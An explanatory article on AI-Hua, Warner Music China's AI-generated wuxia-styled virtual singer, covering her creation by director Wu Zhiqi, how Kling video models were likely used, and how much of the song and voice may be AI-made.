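# AI-Hua, Warner Music China's AI-generated singer

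## Who is AI-Hua, and what did Warner Music China release in January 2026?

AI-Hua (in full Wu AI-Hua, 吴爱花) is a virtual singer who appears only as a character with no human body. The Chinese director Wu Zhiqi created her with generative AI, software that makes pictures, video or sound from written instructions and sample material. Her self-titled song, "Wu AI-HUA", came out with a music video on 12 January 2026. That month, Warner Music China, the Chinese arm of one of the three major music companies, announced a collaboration with Wu Zhiqi and plans to release AI-Hua's music internationally.

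The song is an English rap over electronic dance music with traditional Chinese instruments. According to China Daily's *Building an AI idol* (2026), the audio reached "major global streaming platforms" at the same time as the video appeared, but the article names only NetEase Cloud Music, a Chinese streaming service. Wang's *当AI偷走声音，音乐作品版权如何保护？* (2026), an article on music copyright, reports that the song caught on at Bilibili, a Chinese video site, and on RedNote, a photo and video app known in Chinese as Xiaohongshu. Bandwagon's *Warner Music China launches AI virtual singer Wu Aihua* reproduces posts from AI-Hua's Instagram account.

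The single's official listing, summarised in Music Business Worldwide's *Months after its AI virtual singer Wu AI-Hua went viral* in June 2026, credits Wu Zhiqi as composer, lyricist and producer. The listing also includes arrangers, a vocal producer and a mixer, so a small team made the record, although most coverage presents it as one man's work.

### From a test clip to a record company

Wu Zhiqi (吴志气, sometimes Wu Zhi-Chi in English) trained in graphic design and works as a director and new media artist. Chen (2026) interviewed him for the China Daily feature *Building an AI idol*, and his answers are the main source for how AI-Hua began. He knows a wide range of musical genres and names the films of Stephen Chow, the Hong Kong director of kung fu comedies, as a key influence. He thinks of AI as an extension of his own taste, and told Chen that he could not have made AI-Hua without his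 own sense of beauty.

He started with a clip of 10 to 20 seconds as a "touchstone", a small test of whether the idea worked. In September 2025 he posted a demo on RedNote, and people messaged him urging him to expand the character's world. He says AI-Hua herself "was finished very early", but he kept revising for months. Lengthening this kind of film is slow, and he says even 30 more seconds are "exponentially more work than people think". By January the test had grown into a full music video. It probably runs to more than three minutes, the length Wu Zhiqi mentions when discussing how to hold a viewer's attention.

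Chen and China Daily give no date for the first contact between Warner and Wu Zhiqi, so it is unclear when the company became involved. Warner may have noticed the demo in the autumn and supported the longer version, or it may have taken on a video that was nearly complete. How much it contributed to the project is therefore also unclear. According to the published chronology, the character had an audience on RedNote about four months before her official debut.

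Warner's January press release is mostly about the future. In the passages that China Daily quotes, the company promises to use its "global resources and industry expertise" to advance songs in several languages, international distribution and "cross-cultural collaborations". It wants the spirit of wuxia, the Chinese genre of stories about wandering martial-arts heroes, to stay at the centre of the project. It also hopes to give AI-Hua "a distinctive aesthetic and value system within global youth culture". These passages commit Warner to very little, since they include no song titles, dates or number of releases, but Bandwagon reads them as a sign of long-term development, which is fair given their tone.

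A month later, Wu Zhiqi gave Chen more concrete details. He was experimenting with a track that would pair Hakka, a Chinese language from southern China, with Spanish, and he was also trying African languages. He said AI could not reproduce Hakka accurately, and he had spent more than a month trying to re-create its rhythm through English. Warner had promised multilingual music, and a generated voice can in principle sing in any language. In practice, the result depends on how well the software handles that language, and it handles smaller ones badly. In June, when Music Business Worldwide looked back at the launch, the debut was still the only release it described.

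### The character and her world

AI-Hua looks like a heroine from an old Hong Kong martial-arts film, with sharp features, an upright, almost austere bearing and a white kung fu suit. Wu Zhiqi told China Daily that he never wanted her "soft or conventionally beautiful", and that he dislikes "overly submissive femininity". He describes her as rigid, restrained and tough. He was also reacting against other virtual performers, who tend towards neon, chrome and exaggerated sweetness, and he finds the rush to make virtual humans boring.

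Her surname, Wu (吴), is common and is also her creator's. Her given name is a pun that works only in the Latin alphabet. Ai (爱) means love and hua (花) means flower, so Aihua could pass for an ordinary woman's name, but capitalizing the whole first syllable turns it into "AI". The song's official title writes the name this way, and the Instagram account places the Chinese characters and "AI-HUA" side by side.

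The word wuxia (武侠) combines the words for martial arts and a chivalrous hero. (The *wu* is a different character from the surname.) The genre's heroes wander, live by a code of honour and put right the wrongs that officials ignore or commit. Wuxia began in fiction, and from the 1960s to the 1980s the Shaw Brothers studio in Hong Kong turned it into popular cinema on an industrial scale. Shaw Brothers shot many of these films on its own lot, with built interiors and painted skies. Women could play the lead. In King Hu's *Come Drink with Me* (1966), Cheng Pei-pei plays a swordswoman who sets out to free her brother from bandits.

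Wang compares the look of AI-Hua's video with the Shaw films, and the details in China Daily support the comparison. The picture is deliberately soft and hazy. Mountains and the outlines of pavilions, drawn in a hand-drawn style, sit under a pale pink dusk like a painted backdrop. Large parts of the frame stay empty, following the Chinese pictorial principle of *liubai*, which leaves blank space for the viewer's imagination to fill. The stillness between movements matters as much as the movements themselves. The video also has comic touches, including a pair of tiger claws.

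These accounts describe images and poses far more than events, and the lyric adds an attitude. AI-Hua opens with the line "I don't claim a crown, I just guard my skin". In the Chinese version that Wang prints beside it, she seeks no showy fame and guards only the character of the Wu family. That version fits wuxia, where fighters defend the honour of a family or a school. Both lines are defiant, but the English one leaves out the family, so a listener who follows only the English hears a tough rapper rather than a clan's defender.

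Wu Zhiqi says that he wants his virtual projects to have stories, and that a character needs a world to live in. Most of AI-Hua's world is still only planned. He talked to Chen about giving her friends and enemies, creating more AI-generated characters, and developing a story that could run across animation, music and film. He calls this "living IP". In the entertainment business, IP (intellectual property) means a character or story that its owner can reuse across products. A single music video is not much to build on, and he seems aware of that, since his test for the project is whether her world is different enough for anyone to care.

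The choice of English is part of this design. He told China Daily that if AI-Hua sang in Chinese, the result would be "too seamless, perhaps even predictable". The pictures already place the viewer in a particular era, so he wanted a sound that clashed with them. This is a coherent artistic reason, but English also suits a company that intends to distribute the song abroad, and his account doesn't rule out that this influenced the choice too.

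### Three kinds of virtual singer

People have listened to virtual singers for almost two decades. Press coverage tends to call them all "virtual idols", but they differ a good deal in where the voice comes from and whether a person performs.

Hatsune Miku, a Japanese character from 2007, is the classic voice-bank character, and Luo Tianyi has been her Chinese-language counterpart since 2012. A voice bank is a library of vocal sounds. A company records a person singing syllable by syllable and sells the library with software. A songwriter enters a melody and words, and the software assembles the singing. Anyone with the software can write for such a character, so Miku's songs come from many composers.

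An avatar performer, by contrast, is a person who performs through an animated figure. One example is KONG, from the Chinese agency Dream Maker, which signed a partnership with Warner Music China in June 2026. Dream Maker told Music Business Worldwide that each of its virtual artists has one real performer, whose movements a motion-capture system transfers to the animated figure in real time. KONG can therefore sing live and host livestreams. The agency says KONG ranks first among virtual acts on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, for both audience and revenue in a single stream.

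AI-Hua is a generated singer, with no actor playing the part. Wu Zhiqi produces images and shots with software, keeps the ones he likes and edits them into a finished film. Dao Insights' *Warner Music’s Wu Ai Hua signals China’s next wave* identifies this step as the commercial change, because a record company can now generate vocals and pictures quickly and send them to many markets without needing a ready-made voice bank and animations. Since a generated singer of this sort consists of completed recordings, AI-Hua's video cannot react to a crowd in the moment as KONG's performer can.

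AI-Hua is now one of many AI-generated singers. ABC News' *From stand-up to virtual singers, AI is reshaping entertainment in China* (2026), an Associated Press report from December, describes a Beijing studio that manages about a dozen virtual singers and groups made with AI. They include a dark rock band in underworld make-up, a Tibetan woman who sings while herding sheep, and a rapper in a suit who complains about office life. The studio's head, Lu Xiaoxu, stresses that his staff invent a past and a future for each act as well as choosing its songs. Wu Zhiqi is therefore close to normal practice in the trade when he insists on a world for AI-Hua, though AI-Hua's look is unusual.

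In the Hong Kong newspaper Wen Wei Po's *AI歌手驚人滲透華語樂壇 專家指「完美的平庸」* (2026), Li Qiangjun, a manager at the Chinese company iFlytek Music, distinguishes accounts that offer a striking voice but no face from characters with a full persona and original songs. Datouzhen ("Pin"), a faceless account with more than 1.3 million followers on Douyin, made its name with covers of well-known songs. Yuri, whose video "SURREAL" came out in June 2025, has a persona and her own songs, and AI-Hua clearly belongs in the same group.

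Yuri and AI-Hua still differ in how much people direct them. Yuri's creator, Zhao Hanqing, told Wen Wei Po that a large AI model generates her daily posts from the personality it has for her, without people dictating what she does. Wu Zhiqi doesn't describe such a system for AI-Hua. He says in his interview that he decides what she looks like, which language she sings in and when a scene is good enough, and he says bluntly that this takes a lot of judgement.

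China Daily reports that a human vocal producer extensively edited AI-Hua's voice, so the word "generated" fits her pictures better than her voice.

### Warner, Wu Zhiqi and Kling

The sources agree that Warner's announced partner was Wu Zhiqi, but they describe the partnership differently. Wang identifies Wu as AI-Hua's creator and "Warner Music Beijing" as the company that launched her. Bandwagon writes that she was "developed in collaboration with" him, which could suggest that Warner helped design her. The RedNote demo of September 2025 makes that less likely, at least for her basic look. According to Music Business Worldwide, Warner's promotional artwork presented the event as AI-Hua joining Warner Music China, as a human artist might. A character cannot sign a contract, so any agreement must be with the people or firms that hold the rights to her. None of these accounts reports who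 owns AI-Hua or how the parties share the income.

Kling AI's role is less clear. Kling is the video and image generation service of Kuaishou, a Chinese technology company. The connection is based on the official description of the debut video, which credits Wu Zhiqi as a "Kling AI Creator". Music Business Worldwide cautiously infers from this that he made the visuals with Kling. The inference is reasonable, but the credit describes Wu Zhiqi and could apply to either an ordinary Kling customer or a member of a promotional scheme.

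Some Chinese trade coverage calls Kling a partner in the launch. That may be true in a loose, promotional sense, since a popular video advertises the tool used to make it. But a creator's credit doesn't by itself show that Kuaishou had a formal part in the release, and the passages of Warner's statement that China Daily quotes mention neither Kuaishou nor Kling. It is unclear whether Kuaishou gave Wu Zhiqi money, free use of the service or help with publicity. Any such support would be a reason to be more cautious about enthusiastic accounts of Kling's role in the video.

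## How was the video made with Kling AI?

The official credit is only "Kling AI Creator". A more detailed account, which reads as promotion for Kling, says that Kling O1 kept AI-Hua looking the same from shot to shot and Kling 2.5 Turbo handled fast movement and hands. Wu Zhiqi mentioned only "current AI models" to China Daily. Both Kling models were on the market before the video came out, so their use is plausible, but the source that names them has an interest in crediting them.

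Kuaishou launched 2.5 Turbo on 23 September 2025, according to Bernama's *Kling AI Launches 2.5 Turbo Video Model* (2025), and unveiled O1 on 1 December (Kuaishou, 2025). Wu Zhiqi posted his demo on RedNote in September. Unless he had very early access, he couldn't have used O1 for it, and he could have used 2.5 Turbo only if he posted the demo in the last days of the month. Kling did have an older tool, Multi-Elements Video, that also helps keep characters, objects and settings consistent. Barchart's *Kling AI debuts infinite tools at WAIC 2025* reports that Kuaishou introduced it in January 2025 and upgraded it that summer. Wu Zhiqi had about six weeks with O1 before the video's release on 12 January. That was enough time to add or replace shots, but O1 came too late to shape AI-Hua's basic look because she already existed.

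### From noise to a clip

A video model of this kind starts from random numbers, something like the snow on an untuned television, and changes them step by step until they form a moving picture. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *OmniShow*, set out a common version of the method. An encoder compresses each training video into tokens, small packets of numbers that stand for a patch of the picture over a short stretch of time. Call the tokens of a real clip x₁ and a set of random noise x₀. During training, the developers mix the two:

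xₜ = (1 − t)x₀ + t·x₁

Here t runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (the clean clip). The network receives the mixture and the clip's caption and has to predict x₁ − x₀, the direction from the noise to the clip. If one of the numbers is 0.9 in the noise and 0.1 in the clip, the right answer for that number is −0.8, and ten steps of −0.08 would take it from 0.9 to 0.1.

To make a new clip, the software starts from fresh noise, with no real clip as a target. The network predicts a direction in which to change the noise, the software takes a small step that way, and the process repeats. The early steps set the large shapes and the later ones add detail, and the user's text influences the direction throughout. A decoder then turns the finished tokens back into frames. Because all the frames are generated together, a face usually stays fairly stable within one clip.

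O1 belongs to this family. The *Kling-Omni Technical Report* (2025), by Kuaishou's Kling Team, describes a system with three parts. The first, a language model that can also process images, rewrites the user's request to resemble the descriptions in the training data. The second, the generator, processes words, reference pictures and the emerging video in one shared space. The third enlarges the result and adds fine detail, using the user's references again.

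The developers trained the generator on captioned videos, then on harder tasks such as editing a clip or building one around a reference picture. They then had it produce several videos for the same request from different noise, asked people to pick the better and worse ones, and adjusted the model towards the preferred ones, focusing on movement and visual coherence. Finally, they trained a faster copy to reach the same results in fewer, larger steps, which cut the number of times the network has to run for each video from 150 to 10. This may matter as much as picture quality to a director who throws away much of what he generates, since every rejected attempt takes less computation.

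### Why a face drifts

Each generation starts from new noise, and nothing carries over from the previous one unless the user supplies it again. A description such as "a stern young woman in a white kung fu suit" fits many different women, so the second clip will probably show a slightly different woman from the first, with a narrower jaw or another collar. Both clips match the text, but they don't work as consecutive shots of the same person.

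A reference picture removes much of this freedom. *Domain Shuttle* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) explains one way to use it. The software also encodes the picture into tokens and puts them beside the tokens of the unfinished video. At every step the network compares the two sets, so a patch of cheek in the video can use information from the cheek in the picture.

A frontal portrait still doesn't show the profile, the back of the head or what the mouth does in a shout. The model fills those in from its training, and may do so differently each time. The video can also copy the reference too closely, reproducing its lighting and pose as well as the face. Chen and colleagues argue that a reference should fix things like hairstyle, skin colour and clothing, and leave lighting and style to the text prompt. In their view, much earlier work pursued likeness and lost flexibility.

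Users can also start each clip from the last frame of the one before. This joins the clips smoothly, but any small error in that frame carries into the next clip, and after several clips the character can look noticeably different from the original.

Kling's subject library addresses the missing views by letting the user store several pictures of one character, taken from different angles and with different expressions, poses and lighting, and use the whole set for each new shot. For AI-Hua, a useful set would include her profile and back as well as her frontal face, and at least one picture with her arms raised, since sleeves and hands change most in a fight. The Kling Team writes that this allows "more stable identity preservation", a more modest claim than that of the company's press office, which presented the feature as a complete solution to the problem.

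### From a reference look to a finished cut

Nobody involved has given a full account of the production, so the order of work has to be inferred from Wu Zhiqi's remarks, Kling's functions and how other people make such videos. *AIGC视频生成*, a textbook chapter on AI video from Tsinghua University Press, teaches a standard sequence of planning, choosing tools, generating material and post-production. Wu Zhiqi's description fits this sequence fairly well.

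The first step is to settle the look, which many makers do in still images because they are faster to produce and easier to correct than video. For *Clandestina*, Metaphrenie's AI-generated music video for the French singer Emma Peters, the studio began every frame as a still in the image generator Midjourney. It then ran the stills through six video models, including Kling, and kept whichever output gave the needed result. Wu Zhiqi may also have mixed tools, which the Kling credit doesn't rule out. If he used only Kling, he could have made stills with the image model that came with O1, which accepted up to ten reference pictures for each new still.

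The next step is the storyboard, a row of pictures that shows the action and camera angle in each shot. Wu Zhiqi used one at least for the action. O1 can work directly from a storyboard, and the Kling Team shows examples in which it turns a grid of related stills into a continuous sequence. Kuaishou's researchers had used a similar order in *Kling-Avatar* (2025), a system for long videos of a talking or singing figure. It first makes a rough blueprint of the whole video, then generates the short pieces in parallel, each tied to key frames from the blueprint. This keeps the pieces consistent and prevents an error in one from passing into the next.

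To make a shot in which AI-Hua turns towards the camera, a user of O1 could select her from the subject library, add a still of the pavilion, describe the turn in a sentence and choose a length. O1 also edits existing clips on instruction. Kuaishou's examples include removing passers-by, changing day to dusk and swapping the main character's clothes. If a shot had good movement but the wrong sash, the user might therefore be able to correct the sash without generating the shot again.

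Choosing among the generated shots probably took much of the time. Some faults are obvious, such as a sixth finger, a sleeve that changes length or a face that doesn't match the character's. The director also has to decide whether a technically clean shot has the right bearing for the character, and no setting in the software does this for him. This is presumably part of what Wu Zhiqi means when he says that nothing works without judgement and taste.

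The last step is editing. Kling AI's guide *How to Create an AI-Generated Music Video for Your Song* (2026), published later in January, starts with preparing the audio and ends in a separate editing program such as DaVinci Resolve. Starting with the audio makes sense because the song fixes the length and the beat before any footage exists. At 120 beats a minute, a common dance tempo, a three-second clip covers six beats, and the editor can trim it so that a strike lands on one of them. *Reimagining music videos with AI* (2026), from the Centre for Digital Music at Queen Mary University of London, whose researchers helped develop a system that generates whole music videos, lists alignment with the music among the weak points of current video models. An editor can do this alignment by hand. Wu Zhiqi counts editing, rhythm and pacing among the skills that AI forces creators to learn.

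It is unclear how Wu Zhiqi handled close shots, where AI-Hua's mouth has to match the words she raps. Kuaishou's launch text for O1 doesn't list sound or lip movement among its functions. Kling-Avatar did offer precise lip synchronisation, but there is no evidence that Wu used it. He could also have avoided the problem by cutting away from her mouth.

### How many clips does three minutes need?

O1 produced clips of 3 to 10 seconds. A 180-second video therefore needs at least 18 clips if each lasts 10 seconds, or 60 if each lasts 3, assuming every attempt succeeds. Wu Zhiqi has given no success rate, so the last column below is based on the assumption that one in five attempts is usable. The bottom two rows show the longest clips that Kling's later versions can make.

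| Clip length | Clips for 180 seconds | Attempts if one in five is usable |
|---|---|---|
| 3 seconds (shortest in O1) | 60 | 300 |
| 10 seconds (longest in O1) | 18 | 90 |
| 15 seconds (longest in Kling 3.0) | 12 | 60 |
| 30 seconds (longest in Kling 4.0) | 6 | 30 |

Every row gives the same 15 minutes of generated footage for three minutes of film. These are averages, and some shots will take more attempts than others. If one attempt in five succeeds, the chance that five attempts at a given shot all fail is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. After five attempts at each of 18 shots, the director would still be missing about six.

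The table overstates the advantage of long clips, because a longer clip has more time to go wrong. Suppose instead that each second has a 90% chance of passing without a visible fault. A 3-second clip then succeeds 73% of the time and a 10-second clip 35% of the time. The director needs about 82 short attempts, or four minutes of footage, compared with 52 long attempts, or almost nine minutes. A 30-second clip succeeds only 4% of the time, and the video would require more than an hour of footage. So longer clips save work only if the model also becomes more reliable. Editing adds to the total as well. An editor who keeps 3 seconds of every 10-second clip needs 60 good clips. If one attempt in five succeeds, that takes 300 attempts and 50 minutes of footage.

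Wu Zhiqi said that 30 more seconds are "exponentially more work", but in the table each extra 30 seconds takes the same number of additional attempts, 15 with long clips and 50 with short ones. He was probably speaking loosely, but he has a point, because each shot has to match the others as well as look good alone. Nine clips make 36 pairs that might clash, and 18 clips make 153, so doubling the length more than quadruples the number of possible mismatches. That growth is quadratic. A subject library helps by giving every shot the same reference pictures. If the pictures are reliable, the director can check 18 clips against them and worry much less about the 153 pairs. But the library covers only what he has stored in it, and he still has to match the colour of the dusk or the speed of a gesture by eye.

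### Fights made of poses

The video has a martial-arts heroine, but Wu Zhiqi found the software weakest at fight scenes. He told China Daily in February 2026 that current models "still struggle with complex fight choreography", and that the emotion collapsed if he pushed too hard.

Fights are hard to generate because two bodies touch, hide parts of each other and change direction quickly, and each move makes sense only as a response to the one before. If a forearm disappears behind an opponent for half a second, the model has to show the same forearm again, on the right person.

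*ClayBench* (Kwan, Kong and colleagues, 2026) tests AI video on 200 detailed scene descriptions based on real film shots, with up to six complications added to each, including contact, people passing in front of each other, crossing paths and simultaneous actions. Two AI models from different companies judged the results against a list of yes-or-no facts, with half marks for partial success. Given only a first frame and the text, Kling 4.0, which came out nine months after AI-Hua's video, scored 73% on the basic scenes and about 54% on both the timing and the movement complications. The test has no category for fights, and its instructions run to hundreds of words, so it is stricter than a director who would accept an unplanned result. But a fight involves several of these complications within a few seconds, and a model that gets only about half of them right will not often produce a whole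 exchange of blows correctly.

Wu Zhiqi broke the action into poses, drawing on the films of Bruce Lee, Jackie Chan and Donnie Yen and on Japanese animation such as *Dragon Ball*. He turned each strike into a pose and used each pose as a frame of the storyboard.

A punch might become three stills: the guard, the arm at full stretch, and the body settling afterwards. For each still, the image model only has to get the anatomy right at one instant, and the director can redo the picture until the elbow and fingers are correct before he spends anything on video. He can then give the video model one pose as the first frame and the next as the last, so that it only has to generate the short movement between them, or he can cut straight from pose to pose and let the viewer imagine the blow. The interview doesn't make clear which he did, and he may well have used both. According to Zhou and colleagues,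 pictures help because poses can specify complex interactions that text cannot fully describe.

The method also has respectable precedents. Television animators have long saved money by holding striking poses and drawing very little between them. Hong Kong choreographers often end a burst of moves with a brief, clear pause. Viewers are used to this sort of action, so they are unlikely to mistake the pauses for a fault. The method can make AI-Hua look like a great fighter, but it gives up the long, unbroken exchanges between two fighters that are a large part of what people admire in Jackie Chan.

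The rest of her style also suits the software. China Daily calls the picture "grainy, soft-lit", and haze and grain hide fine details such as skin texture, eyelashes and the weave of cloth, where drift shows first. Large empty areas leave fewer objects that have to stay the same between shots, whereas a street market would have hundreds. A mountain that looks painted, like those in old studio films, doesn't need correct perspective when the camera moves.

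Wu Zhiqi explains these choices by taste, and some technical evidence suggests that he didn't simply accept Kling's output. The Kling Team marked down training videos for blur, jitter and compression noise, and removed videos in which too little happens, so the model should lean towards sharp, busy pictures. The video's soft, still look suits the tool's weaknesses but is unlikely to be its default. Wu probably had to steer the model with reference images or add the haze and grain afterwards, as the makers of *Clandestina* did with colour and lens flares.

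### Did O1 solve the consistency problem?

Kuaishou claimed at the launch that O1 "definitively resolves" the consistency of characters and scenes. The best evidence for this is the Kling Team's own evaluation, which used more than 500 test cases with people, cartoon characters, animals, clothes and props, some involving complex action. Experts and professional annotators compared clips side by side without knowing which model had made which. They compared O1 with Google's Veo 3.1 on videos built from reference images, and with Runway's Aleph on editing. The Kling Team reports that its model came out ahead on every quality measured, including whether a character kept its identity.

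The blind comparison is a strength, but the company designed the cases and chose the competing models. The result is also relative. A model that fails to keep the heroine's face consistent in one clip out of four will beat a model that fails in two, but a director still can't use the failed clip. O1 may well have been better than Veo 3.1 at this task, but the comparison doesn't establish that the problem is solved.

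The evidence for 2.5 Turbo, the other model in the production account, is similar. Kuaishou had professionals compare it blind with rivals, and Bernama gives the results as ratios of wins to losses. On clips that start from an image, the case closest to Wu Zhiqi's method, the ratio was 289% against Google's Veo 3 Fast and 164% against ByteDance's Seedance 1.0. Excluding ties, 2.5 Turbo therefore won about 74% and 62% of the comparisons. These ratios measure overall preference, with no separate figures for fast movement or hands.

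Evidence from outside the company is less clear. The Queen Mary researchers wrote in January 2026, a month after O1's launch, that recent video models often struggle with character consistency. They had a reason to stress the problem, since they were presenting a system meant to fix it, and they didn't single out Kling. Chen and colleagues tested Kling 1.6, which is too old to settle anything about O1. In ClayBench, Kling 4.0 scored 72% on complications of appearance, but this category covers changes of light and people who look alike as well as consistency between shots, so the score doesn't measure consistency alone. O1 wasn't tested. Still, it seems unlikely that O1 had solved in 2025 a problem that its successor only partly solved a year later.

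Kuaishou's later announcements also cast doubt on the word "definitively". In February 2026 the company advertised "stronger consistency" in Kling 3.0, and in October it again promised more stable consistency, this time in 4.0 (Wen, 2026, *Kling 4.0 API正式首发上线*).

Wu Zhiqi's complaint doesn't quite contradict Kuaishou's claim about O1, since he was talking about fights and Kuaishou was talking about faces and settings. The tool may keep a character fairly consistent while she stands, turns and poses, as she does in his video, but fail when she has to fight.

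### What Kling has changed since

Kling has developed quickly, and some of the work described above would be easier now. Version 2.6, released the same winter AI-Hua debuted, generates sound together with the picture. Kuaishou's *Kling AI launches Video 2.6 Model* lists singing and rap among its uses, which shows that the company saw demand for them. A clip with a matching voice is little help, though, to someone who already has a finished song.

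Kling 3.0 followed in early February 2026, about three weeks after the video. According to Kuaishou's *Kling AI Launches 3.0 Model* (2026), it raised the maximum clip length to 15 seconds and could produce several shots in one generation, which should reduce drift between them. Users of its Omni version can set the duration, framing and camera movement of each shot in a storyboard, and can supply a video of a character for the software to copy both looks and voice. The Decoder's *Chinese AI video model Kling 3.0 takes another step* noted that only holders of the top subscription had access at first. It is unclear whether Wu Zhiqi had tried it when he talked about the limits of current models that month. In April the company added 4K resolution (Kling AI, 2026), which matters less for the video's heroine because her style depends on softness.

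The larger change for this kind of film came with Kling 4.0 on 15 October 2026. *可灵AI新一代模型Kling 4.0正式上线，支持最高10-bit HDR、30秒原生直出* (Yang Liang, 2026) relays the company's statement that a single clip can last 30 seconds and that the user can combine up to 15 references and fix up to ten key frames within a clip, where O1 offered a first and a last. This suits the pose method almost perfectly, because a director could place ten poses along one continuous shot. The company also uses an old division in Chinese theatre between *wen* scenes, of talk and feeling, and *wu* scenes, of fighting (the *wu* in wuxia), to claim that Kling had been good at the first and can now do the second. It calls large, fast movement a frequent weakness of AI video, much as Wu Zhiqi had in February.

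Stills have also become easier to match. Kling Image 4.0 produces up to ten coordinated images at once, enough for a character's reference set or a short storyboard (TechNode, *Kuaishou launches Kling Image 4.0 with native 8K generation*, November 2026). But Kling is no longer the obvious choice. Yang Chen writes in *快手可灵发布Kling 4.0* that ByteDance's Seedance 2.5 became many creators' first choice after its release in July.

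Kling 4.0 also accepts a rough guide video, in which plain grey figures move through a plain 3D scene, and this may improve fights more than the longer clips do. Kwan and colleagues had an AI coding agent build such a guide out of simple blocks, then gave it to Kling 4.0 along with the first frame and the text. The timing score rose from 54% to 71%, and the movement score from 54% to 66%. With a guide like this, Wu Zhiqi could plan the movement between his poses as well as the poses themselves, although the guided clips in the test still lost a third of the marks for movement.

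## How much of the song and the voice is AI?

The song's production is harder to trace than the video's. Wu Zhiqi's video credit includes the name of a tool, but the music credits, as Music Business Worldwide summarises them, list only jobs. An arranger decides which instruments play and often builds the beat. A vocal producer works on the timing, pitch and delivery of the voice, and a mixer balances the voice against the other sounds. The article names nobody except Wu, and neither it nor China Daily, Bandwagon or Wang names any music software.

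The summary mentions no singer either. This is expected for AI-Hua, but someone may have recorded the rap at some stage without being credited.

China Daily gives the most specific account of the voice, reporting that "synthesizer-based technology" produced it before the vocal producer began editing. The newspaper doesn't quote Wu on this, so the information could have come from him or from Warner. The phrase is also vague. "Synthesizer" probably translates the Chinese term for singing synthesis, meaning software that produces a singing voice, rather than referring to an electronic instrument. The phrase could also be a garbled reference to Synthesizer V, a well-known singing synthesis program from the Japanese company Dreamtonics, though nothing else connects the song to that program.

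Editing changes how a voice sounds, not where it came from, so the manual editing of AI-Hua's voice doesn't support Bandwagon's conclusion that it is not "purely synthetic". A synthetic voice is still synthetic after a skilled producer has worked on it for a month, just as a human singer is still human after a computer has corrected the pitch of every note. Bandwagon also uses the word "hybrid", which is a fair description of the labour.

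### Three ways to make such a voice

The oldest method is the voice bank, as used for Hatsune Miku. The songwriter enters the words and notes, and the software breaks the words into phonemes, the individual sounds of speech. It then either joins fragments of the original singer's recordings or, in newer programs, uses a neural network to predict how that singer would sound on those notes. The user listens, redraws the pitch curve where it sounds wrong, adds a breath, and tries again.

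Rap needs a lot of this correction. AI-Hua's opening line about guarding her skin has ten syllables. At 120 beats a minute, with four syllables to the beat, each syllable lasts 125 milliseconds. If all ten had the same length and loudness, the line would sound mechanical. Somebody has to stretch "crown" and "skin", hurry over "a" and "my", and let the pitch fall where a speaker's would. With a voice bank, people therefore still supply the words, the tune and most of the performance, and the bank itself depends on the singer who recorded it.

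In voice conversion, a person sings or raps the whole song. The software separates the words, pitch and timing from the timbre, the quality that makes two people sound different on the same note, and rebuilds the recording with another timbre. *"Frühlingsglaube" (Faith of Spring) by Franz Schubert, with AI voice conversion* (Lin, 2025), a student project at the Hong Kong Academy for Performing Arts, turned a singer's voice into that of a little girl. The "AI Stefanie Sun" covers that Wang recalls from 2023 worked the same way, putting the Singaporean star's voice on other people's songs.

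The new timbre need not belong to any one person. In The Playground's *Inside Cheerful Music’s Vision for AI, Virtual Artists*, the Chinese company Cheerful Music explains that it trained its virtual singer Lynn on several licensed human voices to give her a voice of her own. With voice conversion, people still supply nearly everything a listener hears apart from the timbre, including the swagger that a rap depends on.

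A song generator can generate the most of a song, since it produces words, voice and instruments together. Suno, the best-known service, gives "Create a rap song about walking my dog" as an example of a prompt that is enough to make a song, and it also accepts a hummed tune or a tapped beat. According to Sequoia Capital's *Suno's Mikey Shulman*, an interview with the company's chief executive, Suno models raw sound waves and has no music theory built in. It also uses autoregression, meaning it produces the song in order and predicts each new piece of sound from what came before, while the video method described above refines a whole clip out of noise. Suno's developers chose autoregression because they cared more about complete songs than about crisp short clips.

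Other generators take finished lyrics from the user. *JAM*, a research paper on one such model, lists DiffRhythm, ACE-Step and LeVo as recent open examples and presents finer control as its own contribution. A person using such a tool may write every word and still leave the melody, beat and voice to the software. An editor can then separate the voice from the instruments and work on it separately.

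China Daily's description fits a voice bank best, because "synthesizer" is the usual word for that software and using it normally involves long manual editing. Voice conversion is possible if the newspaper used the word loosely, and it would be an easy way to get convincing rap. The article mentions no singer, but this counts only slightly against conversion because the article summarises the credits and may have left someone out. A fully generated song fits worst because it would have given the arrangers less to do, though they might have rebuilt the music around the voice from a generated draft. Producers can also combine methods, such as programming a rough vocal in a voice bank and then converting it.

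Wang notes that Warner Music and Suno agreed in November 2025 to develop licensed AI music together, about two months before AI-Hua's debut, but nothing in the coverage links the agreement to her song.

### Did AI write the words and the beat?

Wang, writing in a Chinese business magazine, treats the song as proof that AI can now take part in core creative work such as writing lyrics and arranging. She relies mainly on Dadong, who works in the content centre of Taihe Music, another Chinese music company. He says a rap producer might once have spent days trying out arrangements to get one decent beat, and he admires both the beat and the rapping on "Wu AI-HUA".

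Dadong, however, is judging as an experienced listener, and the article doesn't describe how the track was made. The good beat is evidence that AI can arrange music only if AI arranged this track, and a good human arranger could equally have produced it. Wang adds that lyrics, melody and arrangement are still obstacles for people who make AI songs, so her claim is more cautious than it first looks.

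The other reports don't settle the question. Dao Insights' remark about generated vocals replacing voice banks is about the industry, and the article gives no evidence about AI-Hua's own voice. Music Business Worldwide says instead that her voice "isn't entirely machine-made", but it cites Bandwagon for this, so it and the Bandwagon article count as one source.

Wang could still be right even though the credits list people for both the lyrics and the arrangement. A credit identifies the person who did a job or is responsible for it, and often the person who gets paid, but not the tools used. A lyricist who picked the best of forty generated verses can receive the same credit as one who wrote every line alone.

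The second lyricist isn't far-fetched. *AI changes the score* (Chen, 2026) reports on an industry white paper which found that professional musicians now widely use AI for lyric ideas, draft arrangements and production help. Tencent Music co-produced the white paper and runs streaming platforms that carry a great deal of AI music, so it has some interest in presenting the practice as normal. Still, the finding makes it risky to assume that a credited arranger worked without AI. Listeners can't reliably tell either. Language Log's *AI generated vocal model* discusses a song by the Taiwanese singer Sandee Chan, who had to reveal that an AI model had "sung" it.

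People also overestimate AI's share of the work. Doudou, who leads the team behind the generated singer VioletZero, told Wen Wei Po that audiences readily dismiss the team's songs as "one-click AI" even when people did much of the work. She, Wu Zhiqi and Warner all have a reason to emphasise the human share, since human authorship adds prestige and affects copyright. But her complaint is believable, because many people will take "AI singer" to describe the whole record, not just the performer.

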